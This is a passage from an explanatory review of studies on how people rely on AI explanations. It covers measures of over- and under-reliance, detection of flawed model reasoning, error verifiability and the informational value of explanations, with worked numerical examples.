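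Readers find errors more easily when an explanation contradicts itself. In Si and colleagues' experiment, when participants without the paragraphs judged correctly despite a wrong explanation, the most common reason (40.7% of cases) was that the explanation contradicted itself. Kim and colleagues also found that people agreed less with wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent. Readers can notice a contradiction by reading carefully, even if they know little about the subject.

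Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, compared contradictions with other faults in an AI's reasoning. Each of 800 crowd workers saw one picture with a short description of a situation, an AI's judgment of whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind it. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that accepts images, wrote the reasoning. The researchers left some of it unchanged and edited the rest so that it skipped an important step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail.

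When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 69.0% of people said yes if it contradicted itself and 66.3% if it included something made up. Only 39.4% said yes if a step was missing, and 15.5% if the reasoning was intact. Readers have to work out what should have been there to notice a missing step. Some may also have thought the step was too obvious to state.

Missing steps were also the most common fault in reasoning that Park and colleagues collected from six more recent models, appearing in roughly 56 to 68% of cases. The models were poor at spotting them as well. When the researchers prompted a model specifically to look for omissions, it found 90% of them but also flagged about half of the reasoning that had no steps missing.

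Park and colleagues also varied the tone by swapping a few words, such as "might" for "definitely". People reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Tone had no significant effect on how much they agreed with the judgment or said they trusted the AI. A confident tone therefore seems to make readers less critical of the reasoning without making them trust the AI more.

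However, these percentages appear to include results for the intact reasoning, since the average for the flawed reasoning alone would be about 58%. Confident wording may have made people less willing to report any error, real or imagined, not just worse at finding real ones. The effect does seem to have been largest for missing steps, where readers have the least text to identify as wrong.

People who missed an error agreed with the AI and trusted it about as much as people who saw intact reasoning. Those who reported an error trusted it much less, at 1.99 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.12. Noticing faulty reasons may have lowered their trust, but the causation could also run the other way. Someone who dislikes a moral judgment may look harder for a fault in the argument, or report one just to express disagreement.

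### What might change with stronger models

People who saw a language model's reasons accepted more of its right answers than people who saw none, whether the task involved facts, exam problems or law-school questions. The results for wrong answers were less consistent. The clearest improvement was on the law-school questions, where students could compare the reasons with the passage and read about every option. One-sided explanations did the most harm when people had no source text to check them against.

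The reasons in these experiments came from models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, all weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Stronger models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but they may also write reasons with fewer contradictions, which would remove the sign of error that readers catch most easily.

The experiments also included far more errors than a user of a strong model would see. The AI was wrong in 22% of cases in the fact-checking experiment, 40% in the puzzles and law-school questions, and 50% in the exam problems. Someone who sees one wrong answer in fifty has much less reason to read the next explanation critically. People may therefore catch a smaller share of errors in everyday use than they did in these studies, even if the explanations are no more persuasive.

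## How over-reliance is measured, and how the measure changes the finding

How many of an AI's errors people seem to catch depends partly on how researchers count. An explanation can increase over-reliance according to one measure and improve people's use of the AI according to another, even when both measures use the same decisions.

Take again the reader who judged twelve medical articles, six with correct AI labels and six with incorrect ones, and accepted five of the correct labels and three of the incorrect ones. The simplest measures are:

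agreement rate = predictions followed / all predictions

over-reliance = wrong predictions followed / all wrong predictions

under-reliance = right predictions rejected / all right predictions

The reader's agreement rate is 8/12, or 67%. Over-reliance is 3/6, or 50%, and under-reliance is 1/6, or 17%. The agreement rate counts following a correct prediction and following a wrong one the same. Over-reliance and under-reliance are informative only together, since a person who rejects every prediction has no over-reliance.

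Numerical estimates need a different measure, because people often settle somewhere between their own figure and the AI's:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |AI's estimate − first estimate|

Suppose an estate agent first values a flat at €4,000 per square metre, sees an AI estimate of €5,000 and settles on €4,300. The agent has moved three-tenths of the way to the AI's estimate, so the advice has a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means the agent ignored the advice, and 1 means the agent adopted it. The weight doesn't show whether the agent moved too far or not far enough, because that depends on the flat's true value.

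To measure how much people rely on an AI, researchers need to record what people do as well as what they report. Sun found only a moderate correlation (0.425) between people's self-reported reliance and how often they followed the AI's advice, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behavior.

### Mistakes people would have made anyway

A person who agrees with a wrong prediction may have believed the same thing before seeing it. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, people who read the model's explanation misjudged 65% of the claims that the model got wrong. The usual formula counts the full 65% as over-reliance. But people who saw only the claims misjudged 51% of the same claims, so the AI and its explanation added 14 percentage points.

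A comparison group reveals such errors only on average. To identify them case by case, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had participants answer first, then see the AI's prediction, then answer again. They proposed two measures:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer / all cases with a wrong first answer and a right prediction

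relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite a wrong prediction / all cases with a right first answer and a wrong prediction

Ideally both measures would be 100%. They leave out cases where the AI confirms the person's first answer, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. They also leave out cases where the person's first answer and the AI's answer are both wrong but the person's final answer is right, which Schemmer and colleagues regard as collaboration.

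Suppose the reader of the twelve articles had also given a first answer to each:

| AI's label | Reader's first answer | Articles | Final answers that followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 4 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 3 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 3 | 2 |

Relative AI reliance is 2/3 (67%), and relative self-reliance is 3/4 (75%). The reader accepted three wrong labels, but the AI changed the reader's mind about only one of them.

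The drawback of this measure is that it uses few cases. If a person and an AI are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the person's first answer will be right and the AI's prediction wrong in only about 4 or 5 of every 50 cases.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. About half saw only the AI's prediction, and the others also saw LIME highlights. Highlights raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance changed little, falling from 71.9% to 69.5% (p = 0.54). The researchers conclude that highlights reduced under-reliance without simply making people follow the AI more. They also think the high self-reliance suggests that people could recognise wrong advice.

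The second conclusion does not follow. Without highlights, people with a wrong first answer switched to the AI's right one 29.6% of the time, and people with a right first answer switched to the AI's wrong one 28.1% of the time. They mostly kept their first answer, whether it was right or wrong. With highlights, the two rates were 38.9% and about 31%, which suggests that people told right advice from wrong somewhat better. But the results are too imprecise to rule out a fall in self-reliance as large as the rise in AI reliance. Final accuracy was not much better than guessing, at 56.3% with highlights and 53.9% without.

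Measuring relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately can reveal a trade-off that a single score would hide. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw feature-based ones, meaning they more often switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one. But they had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation, meaning they more often gave up a correct answer when the AI was wrong.

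### The same results at other levels of AI accuracy

The experiment with the fictional AI system Theta shows how much a conclusion can depend on the measure. These are the average agreement rates that Kim and colleagues found when Theta gave no sources:

| | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
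| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |

Explanations increased over-reliance by 4.6 points, so they did harm by that measure, but they reduced under-reliance by 11.0 points, from 32.8% to 21.8%. People agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones in both conditions, but the difference was smaller with explanations. In that sense, they became slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

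Which change matters more depends on how often the AI is right. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong one was correct. If a is the AI's accuracy, people's overall accuracy is

a × (agreement when right) + (1 − a) × (100% − agreement when wrong)

With the figures above, this comes to the following percentages:

without explanations: 21.8 + 45.4a

with explanations: 17.2 + 61.0a

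If the agreement rates stayed the same, explanations would raise people's overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 29% of the time. If the AI was right 50% of the time, as in the experiment, people would be right 47.7% of the time with explanations and 44.5% without. If it was right 90% of the time, the figures would be 72.1% and 62.7%.

The same calculation changes the conclusion about source links. Links alone led to the least agreement with wrong answers, but adding an explanation led to more agreement with right ones. The explanation would raise overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. Kim and colleagues do not make this calculation, but they note that showing only sources can lower overall accuracy when a model is much more accurate than its users.

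These figures are raw averages from deliberately hard questions. People would probably respond differently to easier questions, or to an AI they had seen give mostly right answers. Kim and colleagues report no significance test for the change in the gap between the two agreement rates, so the apparent improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones may be due to chance.

The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) raises the same problem. Written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from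 wrong.

### Relying too much or on the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definitions of over- and under-reliance can contradict each other. If people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little, since always following it would have been better. Yet in many such studies, most of the lost accuracy comes from people accepting wrong predictions, which counts as over-reliance.

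One approach separates how often a person follows the AI from how well the person chooses when to follow it. The reliance level is the probability that a person follows the AI when its answer differs from their own. This level is compared with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and the case itself, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and always picks the likelier one. A person who follows the AI more often than this ideal over-relies on it, and one who follows it less often under-relies.

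Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on 60 of them and the person on the other 40, and the questions contain enough information for an ideal decision-maker to tell who is right on each one.

| Decision-maker | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Ideal | 60 | 0 | 100 |
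| Follows the AI 70 times, on the best possible cases | 60 | 10 | 90 |
| Actual person, who also follows the AI 70 times | 45 | 25 | 60 |

The most that careful choice could add is 40 correct decisions, the difference between the ideal and the better of two simple policies: always following the AI or never following it. Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of that amount:

reliance loss = (100 − 90) / 40 = 0.25

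discrimination loss = (90 − 60) / 40 = 0.75

A quarter of this person's loss comes from following the AI too often, and the rest comes from following it on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust the AI less would address only the smaller problem.

Guo and colleagues found much the same pattern when they reanalysed the law-school questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. People followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, as the original paper had suggested, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from failing to tell which of the AI's answers to accept, and no type of explanation significantly reduced the loss from either source. Guo and colleagues suggest designing explanations to help people tell where the AI is likely to fail, instead of trying to raise or lower their overall trust.

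They also reanalysed a study of fake hotel reviews by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan (2019), in which the AI was far more accurate than the participants. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the participants' own answers, so the study could hardly have shown complementary performance, whatever explanations it used. Reliance loss was about the same whether participants were told the AI's accuracy or shown a heatmap, but discrimination loss was smaller when they were told the accuracy.

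The method's weak point is its estimate of how well an ideal decision-maker would perform. Almost every combination of text, human answer and AI prediction occurs only once in the data, so nobody can calculate how often the AI is right in identical situations. For their main results, Guo and colleagues let the ideal decision-maker choose as if it already knew the outcome. This sets too high a standard and probably exaggerates the discrimination loss, though they report that a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions. The method also assumes that people choose either their own answer or the AI's, so it does not suit numerical estimates, where people can choose a value between the two.

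### Judging the outcome or the strategy

The usual measures also count following a highly accurate AI as a mistake in the rare cases where it is wrong. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance, because it judges each decision by how the case turned out. In one of their examples, two loan applications are identical and the AI makes the same recommendation for both. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the AI is counted as appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second, although nobody could have told them apart beforehand.

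Some researchers prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the person follows the AI when it is expected to do better than the person, and not otherwise. If a person is right 60% of the time on a task and the AI 99.999% of the time, it is appropriate for an unsure person to follow the AI, even if the AI turns out to be wrong in that case.

Outcome grading can also make very different results look equally good. In Fok and Weld's example of an AI that is right only 10% of the time, a person who can always tell when it is right improves from 80% accuracy to 82%. Someone who can also always tell, but is right only 50% of the time alone, would reach 55%. Both have almost perfect outcome-graded reliance, but the second person gets 45% of the answers wrong.

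In strategy grading, it is hard to decide what information the expectation should use. A photographer who knows only how automatic exposure has performed overall might always leave it on, but one who knows that it often fails in snow should override it there. Whether a decision is a good strategy therefore depends on which facts are taken into account. Guo and colleagues address this by having their ideal decision-maker use everything visible in the case.

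The two standards lead to different conclusions about the experiment with Theta. Theta was right half the time, and in the pilot study fewer than half of the people answered each question correctly on their own. Someone with no other information would have done slightly better by always agreeing with Theta than by answering alone. Many of the decisions that count as over-reliance by outcome were therefore reasonable as a strategy, although participants knew neither figure.

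### Three vocabularies in 22 studies

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures of reliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance, but only 8 reported under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance and 9 used relative self-reliance.

The review sorts the studies into three views. Ten studies took the traditional view, which looks only at the AI's answer and the final decision. Another ten took the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues, which also considers the first answer. Two took a "dominance" view, introduced by Federico Cabitza and colleagues, which asks whether the technology's influence on the decision was beneficial or harmful. The same behaviour can have a different name in each:

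| First answer | AI | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |

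A person who accepts a correction from the AI thus shows appropriate reliance in one vocabulary and a form of over-reliance in another.

The review defines over-reliance inconsistently. Its main text defines it as accepting incorrect advice, but the formula in its appendix counts only right first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, and divides them by all cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. For the reader of the twelve articles, the first definition gives 3/6, or 50%, and the second gives 1/7, or 14%. Dividing the same count by only the cases where the reader was initially right and the AI was wrong gives a third figure, 1/4, or 25%. Comparing over-reliance rates from different studies means little unless the studies used the same formula.

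These measures are all hard to apply to much of what people now do with language models, because they require a known right answer and a clear choice between accepting and rejecting the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis note that generated text often has no single right version, and that users can accept parts of it.

### Error rates, feedback and stakes

An experiment's design also affects its findings, whichever formula the researchers use. As in the car-price experiment, Schemmer and colleagues made their AI wrong far more often than normal. Their classifier was right 86% of the time, but they chose the 16 hotel reviews so that it was wrong about half of them. At its usual error rate, each participant would have seen only two or three errors, too few to measure much.

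Adding errors to the AI's predictions automatically changes overall accuracy but not over-reliance, which is the share of wrong predictions that people accept. People may still behave differently if they notice the extra errors.

Participants often have little chance to notice that the researchers have secretly made the AI worse. Schemmer and colleagues gave feedback only on two practice reviews, and Kim and colleagues gave none. Without feedback, people have to guess how good the AI is from its answers and from what they already believe about AI, so some of the measured over-reliance may be reasonable given what they know. Feedback does not necessarily solve the problem. Bansal and colleagues gave it after every case, and explanations still misled people on two of the tasks. Neither Schemmer's team nor Kim's varied the feedback, so we can't tell from their results how much difference it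 makes.

Participants also have little at stake. Kim and colleagues paid everyone $3.75, and Schemmer and colleagues added 12 cents for each correct decision to a base payment of €5.83. In the maze experiments, people over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more. Half of the studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis acknowledge the limits of recruiting lay people for tasks in which they have no expertise or personal stake. Rates of over-reliance from such studies may be a fair guide to casual chatbot use but are a weaker guide to what a loan officer or a doctor would do.

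### Answering first, and answering fifty times

Relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance and Guo and colleagues' two losses all require the person's own answer. Recording that answer can change the behaviour under study, because someone who has committed to an answer may defend it.

Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked participants to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Participants either saw the AI's assessment at once or made their own first and then revised it after seeing the AI's. They found no clear difference in accuracy between the two approaches. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who answered first followed the AI at closer to the ideal rate, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. Experiments that ask for a first answer may therefore understate how much people over-rely on an AI when they see its answer straight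 away.

The number of cases may bias the results in the opposite direction, because participants often judge 20 to 50 cases in one sitting and may pay less attention as they go. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* with 47 people who each matched 50 short biographies to one of five professions. The AI made one error in every block of five biographies, so the researchers could track over-reliance from block to block. Some people did all ten blocks in one session, while others took a break of at least an hour between blocks. In each group, only some people saw LIME highlights.

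Over-reliance increased during the series. In the single-session groups, the fitted trend rose by about 13 percentage points from the first block to the last. People also sped up. In the single-session group without highlights, the time spent per biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10.

If fatigue caused the increase, short sessions should have prevented it. The increase disappeared only among people who had short sessions and no highlights, and with so few participants, this may be due to chance. Short sessions also did not reduce average over-reliance, and in one of the two analyses, people who had them over-relied significantly more. Highlights did not significantly change average over-reliance in either analysis.

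Zhang and colleagues could not determine whether the long series caused the increase. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so splitting up the task may have been as tiresome as doing it all at once. People may also come to trust an AI as they use it, however the researchers schedule the work. In that case, the later blocks would better reflect how regular users behave, and the earlier ones how new users behave.

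## How studies test whether an explanation tells users enough

Measures of reliance show whether people followed the AI in the right cases, but not whether the explanation gave them what they needed, because someone can decide well by luck or despite an uninformative explanation. Whether an explanation is enough also depends on what the person wants to know. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, give the example of asking why a car is red. "Someone painted it" is a useful answer for police officers looking for a blue car, but not for a physics class.

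Researchers who study AI explanations have tested for three different things under the name of "enough":

- whether the user feels satisfied with the explanation;
- whether the user can predict what the model will do;
- whether the user can tell if this particular answer is right.

An explanation can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. Someone who knows that the newsgroup classifier relies on the word "Posting" can predict many of its labels without knowing which are correct. Someone who reads in a biography that Einstein was born in Ulm can confirm the AI's answer without knowing how the model found it.

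### Satisfaction and the wish to ask more

Satisfaction is the easiest to measure, because a questionnaire is enough. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, and offers a scale of eight statements that users rate from 1 to 5. Three of the statements are that the explanation has sufficient detail, that it seems complete, and that it lets the user judge when to trust the system. Ratings of that third statement show only whether users believe they can judge this.

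The researchers tested the scale by asking eight volunteers to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good ones scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and errors, so a fluent, detailed explanation that is wrong would be a harder test.

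In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen tested whether people's satisfaction matched what they had learned. They asked 189 Americans to choose the ages at which imaginary people should start drawing Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. Participants practised on ten cases, seeing the correct answer after each, and were then tested on ten more. During practice, a third saw no explanations, a third saw empty ones and a third saw useful ones. For someone who should wait until 70, the empty explanation only repeated that filing at 70 would bring the most benefits. The useful one said that the person would live long and should therefore wait for higher monthly payments.

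On the test, people's choices were off by an average of 2.52 years after seeing useful explanations, 3.05 years after seeing empty ones and 2.87 years after seeing none. The difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant. Yet people were about equally satisfied with the AI after either kind of explanation, with ratings within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale.

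People also rated how much the explanations had helped them understand, and those who gave higher ratings did tend to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32). But they gave these ratings after seeing their test results, so they may have been rating their scores more than the explanations.

Asking users specifically about completeness may not show whether an explanation tells them enough, because a high rating may reflect a good general impression of the explanation. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), explanations that people found satisfying also got high ratings for completeness, consistency and trust.

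Researchers can also check whether people want to ask a follow-up question. Kim and colleagues found that explanations more than halved the share who wanted to. But people who ask nothing may not be satisfied. Hoffman and colleagues warn that an explanation can suppress curiosity by overwhelming people with details or making them self-conscious about how little they know. They suggest a checklist of reasons for wanting an explanation, such as being surprised by what the AI did, but it goes only to people who ask. To tell whether the others know enough or have given up, a study would have to question them too.

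### Predicting what the model will do

In a simulation test, people see an input and an explanation and guess the model's output. If they guess well, they have presumably learned something about how the model behaves. Hoffman and colleagues recommend also asking people how confident they are and why they expect that output, since a correct guess alone reveals little about their reasoning.

Simulation tests have become common for language models too. *Justified or Just Convincing?* cites recent work by Harry Mayne and colleagues in which models' explanations of their own behaviour helped to predict it. Such predictions are more useful to developers than to users, who can already see the model's answer.

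In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from simulation tests carry over to real decisions. A simulated AI judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgements with either photographs of four similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

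In the first experiment, 183 people knew how much fat each meal contained and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people did not know the fat content and made the decision themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation and 18 had no AI. Everyone who saw explanations saw both types, each for half of the meals.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
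|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions, AI right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions, AI wrong | 63% | 48% |

People trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar meals when they were predicting the AI's answers, but explanations that listed ingredients when they were making their own decisions. Prediction scores were tied, so researchers could not have used them to tell that similar meals would help people catch more of the AI's errors. People's ratings in the decision task were the most misleading measure, because they favoured the explanations that left people worse at spotting errors. The preferences people reported in the prediction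 task happened to match the better type.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the reversal. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but if they only have to decide about a meal, they can skip it and accept the recommendation. Participants in the first experiment found the ingredient lists more demanding, so people in the second may have skipped them more often. The researchers did not record what people looked at, and they worded the explanations slightly differently in the two experiments. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

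They also asked 11 people to think aloud while making the decisions. Eight preferred similar meals, as in the simulation test, probably because thinking aloud made them pay closer attention to the explanations.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues propose a score called error verifiability, which measures how well a language model's reasons help a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

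A judge, human or AI, first sees only the question and the answer, and decides whether the answer is right. A judge then decides again with the model's reasons. The first verdict sorts the answers into four groups, and the score is the average share of correct second verdicts across the groups:

v = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4

The table shows the four shares for two models on grade-school arithmetic problems. The small model, OLMo 2 7B, solved 75% of the problems, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 solved 96%.

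| Group | Model's answer | Verdict from the answer alone | Correct with reasons, OLMo 2 7B | Correct with reasons, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | Wrong | Accepted | 46.9% | 7.3% |
| v₂ | Wrong | Rejected | 72.3% | 26.3% |
| v₃ | Right | Rejected | 88.6% | 95.0% |
| v₄ | Right | Accepted | 96.2% | 99.1% |
| v | | | 0.760 | 0.569 |

Giving the groups equal weight keeps a judge from scoring well without using the reasons. A judge who accepts every answer is correct in the two groups of right answers and wrong in the other two, and so scores 0.5, even if the model is right 90% of the time. A judge who ignores the reasons and repeats the first verdict also scores 0.5.

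The researchers used three small language models as judges because collecting enough human verdicts would have been too expensive. They compared these judges with 19 undergraduates on 40 competition mathematics problems. Agreement between the models and the students was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is better described as moderate, though the paper calls it high. The students were no more accurate when they saw the reasons. They judged 83.6% of answers correctly without them and 80.9% with them, a difference that may be due to chance.

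Zhu and colleagues then scored seven models from 2024 and 2025 on mathematics and factual questions. They conclude that more accurate models tend to give less verifiable reasons, mainly because their wrong answers are harder to detect. The arithmetic results fit this, but there are exceptions. On competition mathematics, for example, Llama 4 Maverick solved 90% of the problems and had the highest verifiability of the seven, at 0.833.

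The comparison between models has two other weaknesses. A model that solves 96% of the problems fails on only a few, and those errors may be harder to spot whatever reasons come with them. The judges also had room to think when they saw only the answer, but not when they saw the reasons. They may have accepted some wrong answers they had first rejected more because they had no room to think than because the reasons persuaded them.

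The researchers also followed two models through post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. For both models, verifiability rose by 0.05 to 0.13 between the raw and final versions on all four sets of questions. These figures are more favourable than the paper's statement that post-training does not consistently improve verifiability. Most of the gain came when the models learned from sample answers. On arithmetic, verifiability then fell slightly when they learned from people's preferences between answers, perhaps because this made the reasons for wrong answers more fluent.

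The researchers also tried rewriting the reasons without changing the answer. Numbered steps, formal wording and shorter text had mixed effects, and all three lowered verifiability on arithmetic. Adding hedges to the answers the model was least confident about barely helped, because its confidence poorly predicted which answers were wrong.

Two methods worked, each for a different kind of question. For mathematics, a model compared the solution with alternative solutions to the same problem and rewrote it to point out doubtful steps, which raised verifiability by 0.02 to 0.08. This did not reliably help with factual questions, so for those a stronger model checked each claim, and the rewritten reasons included a note on any claim it found false or could not verify. Verifiability rose by 0.03 to 0.09. Both methods add information that the original reasons lacked. The judges were again language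 models, so the gains for human readers are unknown.

### How much an explanation could add

A verifiability score does not show how much better people could have done. To estimate that, Guo, Ustun and Hullman, in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, imagine an ideal user who, like the ideal decision-maker used to measure reliance, always makes the best choice that the available information allows. It seems natural to calculate an explanation's value for this user as

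value = best score with the explanation − best score without it

Suppose 60 of 100 articles belong to a topic, and users decide whether each one does. An AI gives its prediction for each article, and some users also see highlights.

| Who decides, and what they see | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Ideal user, no information about individual articles | 60 |
| Ideal user, highlights only | 75 |
| Ideal user, article and prediction | 90 |
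| Ideal user, article, prediction and highlights | 90 |
| Real users, article and prediction | 70 |
| Real users, article, prediction and highlights | 76 |

For an ideal user who has the article and the prediction, the highlights are worth 90 − 90 = 0. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that the same holds for any explanation derived only from data and predictions the user already sees. Two articles with the same text and the same prediction always get the same highlights, so the highlights give the ideal user no new way to tell cases apart. An explanation could still be valuable to the ideal user if it revealed information available only to the model, such as a patient's earlier test result.

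The same highlights can help real users, who miss things. Someone who skims may take in a highlighted sentence but not the whole article, and someone with little time may use the highlights to check quickly whether the prediction fits what they know. But a user who knows nothing about the subject or the model benefits only if the explanation directly conveys how likely the answer is to be right, which is consistent with the proof by Chen and colleagues.

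Because the simple subtraction gives zero, the paper measures the potential for improvement differently. It takes the ideal user's score with the data and subtracts the score with no information about individual cases, here 90 − 60 = 30. It then calculates how much of this potential people's unaided decisions leave unused. If the ideal user, given only those decisions, could do no better than accept them, the unused part is 90 − 70 = 20. The highlights added 6 correct decisions, or 30% of the unused part.

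Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied the method to the study of fake hotel reviews by Lai and Tan. Heatmaps raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points and similar examples by about 8. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, although those words carry no information about whether a review is fake. So an improvement in accuracy doesn't prove that people used the information in the explanation, because they may just have read the review more carefully.

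The researchers also dispute the theory that explanations help only if they let people verify the answer. A warning that the model is often wrong doesn't help people verify the answer, but it may lead them to use knowledge they would otherwise have neglected.

The main difficulty, as with the two reliance losses, is estimating the ideal score when almost every case is unique. Researchers have to group similar cases and treat each group as a single case, so the ideal score they get depends on how they group the cases.

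In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a related method on data from people who judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information. People's decisions contained about 15% without the AI's predictions and only about 30% with them, so people left much of the information in the predictions unused.

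The same researchers designed an explanation to reduce that kind of loss by highlighting the facts from which the AI had learned something that people's estimates tended to miss. They tested it with 421 people who estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI's estimate. People's errors fell by 6.9 percentage points when the highlights were added to an ordinary feature-based explanation, compared with 5.9 points with the ordinary explanation alone and 6.0 with no explanation. The researchers had made two of the facts unintelligible to people but not to the AI, which ensured that the AI had information people lacked. With another AI that did not use those two facts, errors fell by only 5.3 points when people saw the highlights.

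### What a study must record to show early stopping

The same method can estimate what people lost by not opening a document. Guo and colleagues define the value that an item could add to decisions people have already made:

added value = best score using the decision and the item − best score using the decision alone

If an unopened document only repeats information people already used, they lost nothing by skipping it. To show that people stopped checking too early, a study therefore has to record which items were available, how much effort each took to open, and which ones each person opened before deciding. It also has to determine what difference the unopened ones would have made.

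Suppose people judge 100 claims, with two documents available for each. They earn 10 points for each correct judgment and lose 0.2 points for each document they open. People who see an explanation typically open one document per claim and judge 70 claims correctly. An ideal user who had their judgments and the unopened documents would get 80 right. Opening the second document could therefore have added as many as 10 correct judgments, or an average of 1 point per claim, well above the 0.2-point deduction for opening it.

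Real readers would gain less than an ideal decision-maker. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) acknowledges this limit in its own method, which also measures the ideal gain. To find the real gain, the researchers could require a randomly chosen group of participants to open both documents. If that group judged 74 claims correctly, the second document was worth 0.4 points per claim, and the other participants had stopped too early on average. If the group judged only 71 correctly, the document was worth 0.1 points per claim, and stopping was sensible.

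Researchers have to assign the requirement at random because people who choose to open more documents may differ from those who don't, as with the clicks on Theta's sources. They should also average over many similar claims, so that the outcome of one claim doesn't determine whether they judge stopping to be a good strategy.

To show that the explanation caused the early stopping, the study needs the same measurements from people who saw the AI's answer without an explanation. If they also skipped the second document and their results suffered just as much, the explanation did not cause the early stopping. Comparing cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong would show whether people skipped documents when they most needed them.

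Recording clicks is not quite enough, since people can open a document without reading it. Eye-tracking or a question about its content would help detect this.

The fact-checking experiment with two documents per claim came closest to this design. The researchers recorded which documents people opened and included a group that saw no explanation. To find out what the unopened documents would have changed, they would also have needed to require a randomly chosen group to read both.

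## Can the display be changed so that people keep checking?

Researchers can require people in an experiment to open a second document, but few companies would make their users do that for every answer. Companies can more easily change the display, for example by adding sources, which *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes as having a more balanced effect than explanations. They could also delay the AI's answer, leave out part of the explanation, or replace the recommendation with evidence on both sides.

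Changing the display helps to test the competing views. If people stop checking because they see an answer with a reason beside it, they should accept fewer errors when the answer comes later or not at all. If the ease of checking matters more, delaying the answer should help only when the display contains something that can expose the error. Most studies of these designs recorded only people's decisions, so they give indirect evidence about how much people checked.

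### Deciding first, waiting or asking for the answer

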